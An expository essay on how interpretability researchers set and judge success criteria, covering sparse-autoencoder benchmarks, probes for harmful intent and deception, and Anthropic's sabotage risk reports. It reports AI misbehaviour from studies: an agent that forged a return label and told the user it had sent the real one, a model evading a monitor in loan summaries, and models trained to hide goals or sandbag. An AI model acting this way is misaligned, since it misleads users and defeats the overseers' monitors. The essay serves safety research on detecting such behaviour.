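In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the misses led to a new hypothesis. Jordan McCann trained a model with 104,448 parameters to keep track of nested brackets, and set four numerical bars for a complete explanation of it:

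- The difference between the explanation's output probabilities and the model's, measured by a standard statistic called KL divergence, had to be below 0.0001.
- The mismatch between their weights had to be below 0.001.
- The predicted and measured effects of altering one component had to have a correlation above 0.99.
- The predicted and measured effects of removing one component also had to have a correlation above 0.99.

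The explanation missed the first threshold, with a difference 1.74 times the limit. McCann kept the threshold, reported the miss, and traced most of it to how the model counts the depth of nested brackets.

The explanation passed the other three bars, but McCann acknowledges that these passes mean little. The explanation was a labelled copy of the trained model, so its weights matched automatically. On the two correlations, McCann's original prediction method had done badly, scoring between −0.63 and 0.59 in five models, and McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements. Setting a threshold in advance achieves little if the researcher can later choose a method that is bound to pass it.

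McCann learned more by applying the explanation to four other models trained on the same task. Three of them met the threshold for output probabilities, but all four missed the other thresholds by a wide margin, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann therefore suspected that the models hold the same information in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed badly on another, but after McCann rotated the activations, it worked almost as well as on its own model. Rotation also restored most of the performance across nine versions of a language model with about 70 million parameters. None of the four thresholds applied to this hypothesis, so it is an exploratory finding that McCann then replicated.

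McCann counts one deviation from the original plan, a change to the training method. The text describes at least three more: the new prediction method, a different way of building the explanation, and a test on 10 million samples instead of 100 million. McCann disclosed all of them, but a reader who relied on the stated count would miss the change that guaranteed two of the passes.

Eftekharizadeh's 8-billion-parameter model was the largest in these studies, and McCann's bracket model was tens of thousands of times smaller. It is unclear how well the methods would work on the much larger models that leading developers release. McCann expects that testing every component would already take too much computation in a model with billions of parameters, so researchers would have to estimate the result from a sample.

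### Are thresholds arbitrary in a young field?

Nobody has a theory for why a control should account for less than 50% of an effect, rather than less than 40% or 60%. Critics could reasonably object that such thresholds give a false impression of rigour while the field is still working out what to measure.

Lan and colleagues accept part of this objection. If experience shows that the right threshold for calling an intervention successful varies from case to case, they would have guidelines require minimum practices, such as testing on benchmarks that resemble real use, instead of an exact figure. If researchers skip a practice or cannot follow it, auditors would estimate how uncertain that leaves the claim.

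They are less sympathetic to the view that it is too early for standards. They argue that early attempts will be imperfect but will show where researchers disagree, and that the literature may become too varied to organise if the field waits. They also expect guidelines for general methods such as activation patching and steering to last, even though individual techniques change quickly.

This is a good answer for shared standards, but a threshold for a single study needs much less agreement. Lan and colleagues themselves suggest that a proposed circuit should preserve the model's behaviour within a "predefined tolerance".

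The exact threshold also matters less for some results than for others. The scrambled-label direction in Llama-3.2-3B reproduced at least 61% of the effect, so a limit of 40%, 50% or 60% would have given the same verdict. McCann's explanation would have passed if the limit had been 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. Both authors published the measured value next to the threshold, so readers can apply a different limit.

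Choosing the wrong measurement can do more damage than choosing a debatable threshold. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The researchers judge each component by its effect on the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors measure its effect on the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", and find that several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. A stricter threshold on the original measurement might not have exposed the problem.

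### When a passed threshold fits more than one explanation

Even a good measurement may fit two explanations. Lee and colleagues describe an English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers could preregister that the neuron must fire on 99% of sentences about doctors, and it could easily pass without showing which explanation is right.

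To draw a causal conclusion from data, a researcher needs assumptions that rule out other explanations. Economists call this the problem of *identification*. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how ten well-known interpretability papers handled these assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. None included a test designed to falsify its causal claim, and only three came close. Five treated a performance score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats.

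One of the ten papers proposed the circuit for indirect object identification that Mahale later used as a test case. Lin and Liu argue that the paper's causal claim assumes at least that the circuit includes every pathway contributing to the behaviour and that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Another paper in the sample found that patching can produce the expected change in behaviour through such a dormant pathway. A researcher could therefore set a demanding threshold in advance, meet it honestly, and still be wrong about the mechanism.

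The audit has clear limits. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. When they extended the audit to 30 papers, they again found no dedicated section in any of them, but this time the coders read only abstracts and basic details. Coders could rarely tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, so the larger sample adds little to that finding. Whether a paper has a separate section is also partly a matter of presentation, since it could explain its assumptions well under another heading.

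Lin and Liu's recommendation does not depend on the exact counts. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Eftekharizadeh did much of this for the result on Llama-3.2-1B by pointing out that the swap changed both the recommended option and its agreement with the answer. Finding out which change explains the result would take a new experiment that changes the recommended option but keeps its agreement with the answer the same. Lowering the limit from 0.50 to 0.25 would not have separated the two explanations.

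## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

Researchers can define success as outperforming a specific simpler method, rather than reaching a chosen number. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders had performed worse than a method that takes much less compute, and that the team was making research on them a lower priority.

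Researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. The DeepMind team had mostly judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations from a small number of features. It now wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give autoencoders an advantage.

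### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful prompts. These prompts still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model no longer refused. The team also disguised some innocent prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

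The team compared a baseline linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, with probes that could use only one autoencoder feature, or between 2 and 50. It expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data. It thought the autoencoder probes might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

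The linear probe instead generalized better than the probes built on autoencoder features. It scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes using about 20 features also did almost perfectly on familiar data, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team then trained linear probes on the original autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the information the autoencoder lost mattered mostly on unfamiliar data.

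The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for any other method to do better, so the autoencoders could not have won by a meaningful margin. The team could have discovered this by running the linear probe first, and then looked for a harder task.

### What the team decided before and after the results

Smith and colleagues say that success would ideally have meant beating the baseline, but that "even just coming close while being non-trivially different" would have counted. They do not define "close" or cite a dated record of this standard. Probes with five or more features largely closed the gap with the baseline, so a team that wanted to defend its investment might have declared success.

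After the first disappointing results, the team suspected that it had trained its autoencoders on too little chat data. It trained new ones on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones, which closed about half the gap. Several variations on the fine-tuning made no clear difference. So many attempts would be a reason to doubt a positive result, but they make this negative result more convincing because they gave the autoencoders more chances to succeed.

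One change helped the baseline, a linear probe, instead. Inspecting autoencoder features helped the team find and remove accidental clues in the training data, such as the fact that only the harmless prompts included questions. A probe trained on the original data would probably have learned those clues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

The team had not decided beforehand what it would conclude if the autoencoders lost. Afterwards it was unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have won. Better autoencoders might help if the ones tested had missed the relevant concepts, but they would not help much if harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts. A commenter on the post added that the model's concept of harmful intent could differ slightly from the one in the datasets, and suggested predicting whether the model would refuse. Writing down in advance what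 a loss would mean would have raised these questions while the team could still change the task.

The team also relied on judgement, after seeing its results, when it decided to change direction. Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. They also cited other groups' negative results in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the shortage of clear successes. This evidence was not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the main probing study it cited. The team kept autoencoders as one tool among several and turned to other subjects, including model organisms and models that reason at length before answering.

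### How a baseline can replace a threshold

An autoencoder probe that scored 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts would look much less impressive next to a simpler probe that scored 0.999 than it would by itself. A baseline adjusts the standard to the difficulty of the task, which a fixed threshold cannot do, and researchers don't have to justify choosing 0.90 over 0.85.

Researchers still control how hard they work on the baseline. That effort changed the findings of the probing study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group wrote that it was "initially tricked by promising results" and that the improvements disappeared when it looked hard for a strong baseline. It had published a more favourable post a few months earlier. A weak baseline can mislead readers as badly as a switched outcome, and it is harder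 to spot because the article reports the comparison openly.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, compare two studies that used different probes as baselines for autoencoder classifiers. In the first, the classifiers did well against probes that read only the activations at the last word. Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that could draw on the whole text, and the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

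Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of good baselines improves results. The autoencoders outperformed the baselines on some individual datasets, but no combination that included them consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. This is close to the test that Anthropic's retired goal needed, because it measures what interpretability contributes beyond the other available methods.

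A fair comparison must also give both methods similar information. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that even simple baselines beat autoencoders at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. When labelled data was used to select and describe the features, autoencoders performed close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and served as the benchmark's reference. This helps anyone who has labelled data, but much of the appeal of autoencoders was that they might reveal things nobody had thought to label.

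The interpretability researcher Sam Marks commented on the DeepMind post that it may be very difficult to collect examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe. Without such examples, nobody can train the linear probe properly, and a sparse autoencoder's loss to a probe on an easier task is little evidence of which method would help. A developer whose criterion is beating a baseline should therefore specify in advance what data and how much tuning each method gets, and what margin counts as a win.

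### Scores that partly random networks can match

Before comparing sparse autoencoders with practical baselines, researchers often judged them by whether their features looked meaningful. In a common test, a language model describes a feature, and researchers then measure how well a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers and training autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the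 scores fell to about chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those in the random models did not. The standard score did not reflect this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

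These comparisons are less damning than they look, because the most successful version was only loosely tied to its random start. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Such a direction can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space usually have a similarity near 0, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. Completely freezing the directions cut the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. But it left the probing score unchanged at 0.70 in one comparison, so that score, at least, is weak evidence of whether the learned directions are meaningful.

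Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in the more realistic version, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

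The benchmarks are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard set, five times on the same autoencoder. On one version of a test, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the best test, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough. Two of the tests could give an autoencoder lower scores the longer it trained. In a comparison of four similar designs, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than random variation.

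Anyone setting a threshold for an interpretability score should therefore first run the test on a random network and repeat it several times. If the threshold requires accurate descriptions for 85% of a model's features, and a random network also reaches 85%, passing is not evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

### Measuring progress with proxy tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team drew on its experience to propose a general programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a *proxy task* that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, the proxy might be an exercise like Anthropic's, in which blue teams searched a model for a planted flaw. The paper also recommends trying simple methods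 first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

The team argues mainly from its own experience. It spent months improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. It thinks it learned much more from practical tasks, including that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for.

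Parts of the programme resemble preregistration. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a specific intervention. The team advises researchers who are exploring to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and to drop the project if they cannot find a task that confirms their insight by then. But it allows them to choose the task after they have the insight. That is reasonable for exploration, but a researcher who tries six tasks and reports only the one that worked has the same problem as trial investigators who choose their outcome after seeing the results. Making a new prediction about a different model would be a better test.

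The team warns that people can optimise a proxy until it stops measuring what they care about. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends looking for such failures and changing the proxy when necessary. In a safety case, the developer would also have to record when it changed the proxy and whether it had already seen a bad result.

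### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares pursuing this aim to using a proper debugger instead of guessing at a fault from a program's printed messages. Future AI may be very different from current models, and Gao thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

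Gao still sees a role for measurement. One proposed test replaces a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts, to check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. Gao admits that researchers have little incentive to choose stricter tests, because their results will look less impressive. Registered reports could help with this.

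It is also unclear what score would be enough. In an earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that an explanation of GPT-4 might have to account for about 99% of its performance, because much weaker models already achieve most of it. An explanation that covers 90% could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable and potentially more dangerous. Another participant replied that the important differences may lie in a few places, which an overall percentage would not capture.

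Other critics worry about what proxy tasks reward. In the comments on the DeepMind programme, Richard Ngo argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that pragmatic work might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, a member of the DeepMind team, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for results, and predicts that the second will crowd out the first because its scores are easier to read.

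For safety arguments, the choice of success criterion depends on the claim. To claim that a monitor catches harmful requests, a developer needs a good score on realistic requests but doesn't need a full explanation of the model. The claim that a model contains no hidden goals is about everything inside the model, which is much closer to what Gao's strictest tests measure, and no current method scores above zero on those tests.

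### What readers could not learn from the post

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical uses of autoencoders. The DeepMind post added some, and they were more persuasive because the team had itself built and released a large set of autoencoders. The post also described failed attempts to fix the autoencoders, which articles often omit. Yet the team published the work as informal notes because it did not consider the work a good fit for a paper.

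Smith and colleagues describe a project on whether autoencoders help with practical tasks, "notably" detection on unfamiliar data, but they do not list any other tasks the project tried. The omission matters because ten losses out of ten would be much stronger evidence than one loss and several near-ties. Results also depend on the task, since the team later cited a study in which autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, though not on English text alone. Outsiders cannot repeat the harmful-intent test exactly, because some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal Google dataset. The team could have kept that dataset private and still published a dated list of the tasks it planned to try, with the result of each.

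## Setting a threshold for a deception detector

The linear probe that outperformed DeepMind's sparse autoencoders looked for harmful intent in users' prompts. Researchers also train probes to detect deception by the model itself. A probe only produces a score, so the developer has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

### From activations to an alarm

The usual method comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

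1. Collect simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present each statement as the model's own response, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
3. Record the model's activations at one layer, but leave out the end of each statement. Otherwise the probe might only learn to recognise whether a statement is true.
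4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each number in the activations a weight, so that the total is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.
5. Score a new response by averaging over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

The Apollo researchers ran the probe on ordinary chat responses from the Alpaca dataset and set the alarm threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. This fixes the false alarm rate on ordinary data without requiring any examples of deception.

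The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in Apollo's tests, which included a simulated trader that hid insider trading and a model that deliberately underperformed. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Apollo reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at the 1% threshold.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's code. The method called for averaging the token scores in each response and setting a threshold that 1% of responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set a threshold that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. One possible reason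 is that most of the pooled tokens come from long responses, so short responses with high scores barely affect the threshold. Under a preset criterion of 90% detection at 1% false alarms, the correction would have turned a pass into a fail, so a plan should include the calibration code as well as the criterion.

### One probe, several verdicts

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. One agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote a fake label, emailed that instead, and told the user it had sent the real one. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims like this and tested it on 37 runs that contained such a claim and 295 that did not.

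The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 7 of the 37 runs at a 1% false alarm rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. AUROC averages over every possible false alarm rate, including rates far too high for practical use, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if it does badly at the rate the developer needs.

Detection and false alarm rates also depend on whether they are counted per turn or per run. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, and the runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.99^16).

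Neither AUROC nor the detection rate depends on how common deception is, but the share of alarms that are genuine does:

share genuine = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose that a detector has 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and that one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. A million transcripts then include 100 deceptive ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are genuine, or fewer than 1 in 100. If one transcript in 100 were deceptive, the same detector's alarms would be genuine 48% of the time.

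The table applies some invented criteria to the *AgentDecept* probe.

| Criterion named beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of at least 0.95 | 0.979 | pass |
| At least 50% detection at 1% false alarms | 19% | fail |
| At least 50% detection at 2% false alarms | 57% | pass |
| At least 1 alarm in 10 genuine, if 1 run in 10,000 is deceptive and 5% of honest runs trigger an alarm | 1 in 500 | fail |

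A developer who chose the criterion after seeing these results could therefore report either a success or a failure without misstating a number.

A low share of genuine alarms can be acceptable if alarms take little effort to check. In the worked example, reviewers would read about 1% of the transcripts and find 90% of the deceptive ones. Shutting down the model at every alarm would be unreasonable when so few are genuine. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about fraud against people, also says that the acceptable share depends on the consequences of acting on an alarm. Because nobody knows the base rate precisely, it recommends reporting the share of genuine alarms for a range of plausible rates.

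### Newer detectors and thresholds that shift

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. It trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, and the more complex probes could read several layers and many tokens at once. In one test, AI agents secretly worked on a task the user had not requested. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read the agents' actions as text. But at a 1% false alarm rate on the biggest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than a text monitor did. A developer who had preregistered AUROC as the measure might have dismissed an important improvement.

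However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds using the honest steps in the test data itself. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it does not show that the false alarm rate would stay at 1% on new data. Other studies suggest that it often would not. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms flagged 14 of 75 honest test cases, or 19%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a related kind of probe in 20 subject areas. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one area typically produced 7% in another, but 26% or more in the worst cases. The probes' AUROC was nearly as high in the new areas, so it did little to reveal the problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic, which is a reason not to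 rely on Alpaca alone.

The developer also needs enough honest examples. Suppose that the threshold is the highest score among n honest transcripts. To be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is no more than f, the developer needs

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

This requires 29 transcripts for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of the datasets in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23. In the base-rate example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be genuine, and confirming a rate that low would take roughly 33,000 honest transcripts.

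Detection rates are no more stable, because they depend heavily on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe on ten datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984. Across 2,000 variants of the probe, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Using the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues make clear that they chose those instructions after seeing the results. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar variation. One probe flagged 91% of lies about whether the speaker was a human or an AI, but only 1% of cases in which a model denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

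Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. They trained these models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold from Alpaca was wrong for these models.

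### The missing examples

All these results assume that researchers know which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack reliable examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most. In strategic deception, an AI system tries to create a false belief in someone else to achieve something. To label a response as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

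Some behaviour misleads without any aim of changing what someone believes. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any thought about what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is trying to change an opponent's mind. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it planned to fool the monitor or acquired a habit, like the dog.

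Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive or just playing a character. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about snapping to attention, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same ambiguity because it tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

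A model may also give a wrong answer because it is trying to follow instructions. A user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer would help create a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, but it readily abandoned the characters in the MASK prompts when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said so.

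### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think each is useful but that none removes the difficulty.

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** This avoids having to identify the model's aim, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach, and trained on statements that contradict something established earlier in the transcript. That makes labelling much easier, but it leaves out statements that are true but misleading.
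- **Use the model's written reasoning as evidence.** A model that writes "I will hide this" has settled the question. A detector tested only on such cases might fail on deception that the model doesn't put into words, which is where a probe would be most valuable.
- **Train model organisms.** Researchers can reward a model for saying false things, but it may learn a reflex or come to believe them. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most of the existing open models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked their own models' beliefs through written reasoning, which gave an advantage to a detector that reads the reasoning. They also point out a circularity, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.
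- **Study deception that arises naturally.** Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. Nobody had to train them to lie for the experiment. Even so, a censored answer could be a trained reflex, so these examples do not settle the question of strategy.
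- **Hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on complex ones.** They might, and Smith and colleagues do not predict that this will fail. Their objection is that nobody can test it without reliable examples of the complex cases.

### An exact threshold for the wrong thing

A developer could register a criterion of 90% detection at 1% false alarms, follow the plan exactly, and still not learn whether the detector finds deception. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one of the datasets in Liars' Bench, a popular benchmark for lie detectors, and it disputed the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies. If the checker was right and those responses were not lies, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the supposed lies and fail the 90% criterion. A detector that flags a model whenever it plays a dishonest character could pass a benchmark built from role-play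 but would be of little use against a model that really intends to deceive.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose researchers train a probe only on cases where the model is supposed to tell the truth and does. The true answer and the answer the model was told to give are then identical, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe has learned to recognise. When the model is told to lie, the two answers differ and the labels reverse. If the probe then has an AUROC of 0.1 as a detector of truth, it has an AUROC of 0.9 as a detector of the instructed answer. More data of the same kind would make these numbers more precise but would not show which description is right.

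Zhang and colleagues' probe also scored well, but its score needs careful interpretation. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it had no access to Gemini's internal state, only to GLM's representation of the text. That may be enough to flag false reports, but the score is not evidence that a probe can detect a deceptive model's intentions.

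Developers could also blame doubtful labels for a missed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them but only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths. They concluded that this model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports their explanation. But a developer could explain away almost any miss this way. The plan should therefore state how the researchers will check the model's beliefs, and they should exclude doubtful cases before running the detector.

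### Features labelled as deception

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way to avoid training on doubtful examples, because some of their features already have labels written by language models, such as "deception and betrayal". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested whether such features activate when a model lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the opposing side and has a strong incentive to lie about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma 2, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. They then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model continued to lie. The same method could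 stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself evidently worked.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' labels. In an insider-trading test, the overall pattern of features separated responses in which the model made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution, so they may have reflected the trade rather than dishonesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ran some models only twice. The results are still a good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" feature as reassuring until researchers have shown that it activates on known lies.

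### Combining imperfect detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the *strong hope*, a detector could justify a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They consider this hope well out of reach. Under the *weak hope*, detectors are one of several auditing tools, and even a detector of general misbehaviour would be useful. The weak hope is a reasonable reply to much of the criticism, because weak pieces of evidence can add up.

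Suppose the developer in the base-rate example adds a second detector, also with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and investigates only transcripts that both flag. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and about 100 of the 999,900 honest ones. The share of investigated transcripts that are deceptive then rises from under 1% to about 45%.

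The two detectors' results must be independent among the honest transcripts and, separately, among the deceptive ones. Two probes trained on the same pairs of instructions are unlikely to meet this condition, since both might fire on a harmless spy story. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, there would be about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100, and only 1.6% of the alarms would be genuine.

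Independence matters just as much when neither detector flags a transcript. If each detector misses 10% of deceptive transcripts, both would miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but they could both miss 10% if they fail on the same transcripts. A developer can measure how far the false alarms overlap by running both detectors on ordinary transcripts, provided that nearly all of these are honest. Measuring how far the misses overlap requires deceptive transcripts with reliable labels, which Smith and colleagues say researchers lack. Using several detectors to decide which transcripts to investigate is therefore easier to justify than treating the absence of flags as evidence that a model is honest.

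## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. In these reports, it has had to decide how much weight to give the absence of warning signs. Interpretability played almost no part in the first report and a modest part in later ones.

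### A pilot report without interpretability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by a model, such as corrupting safety research or planting a weakness in important code, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

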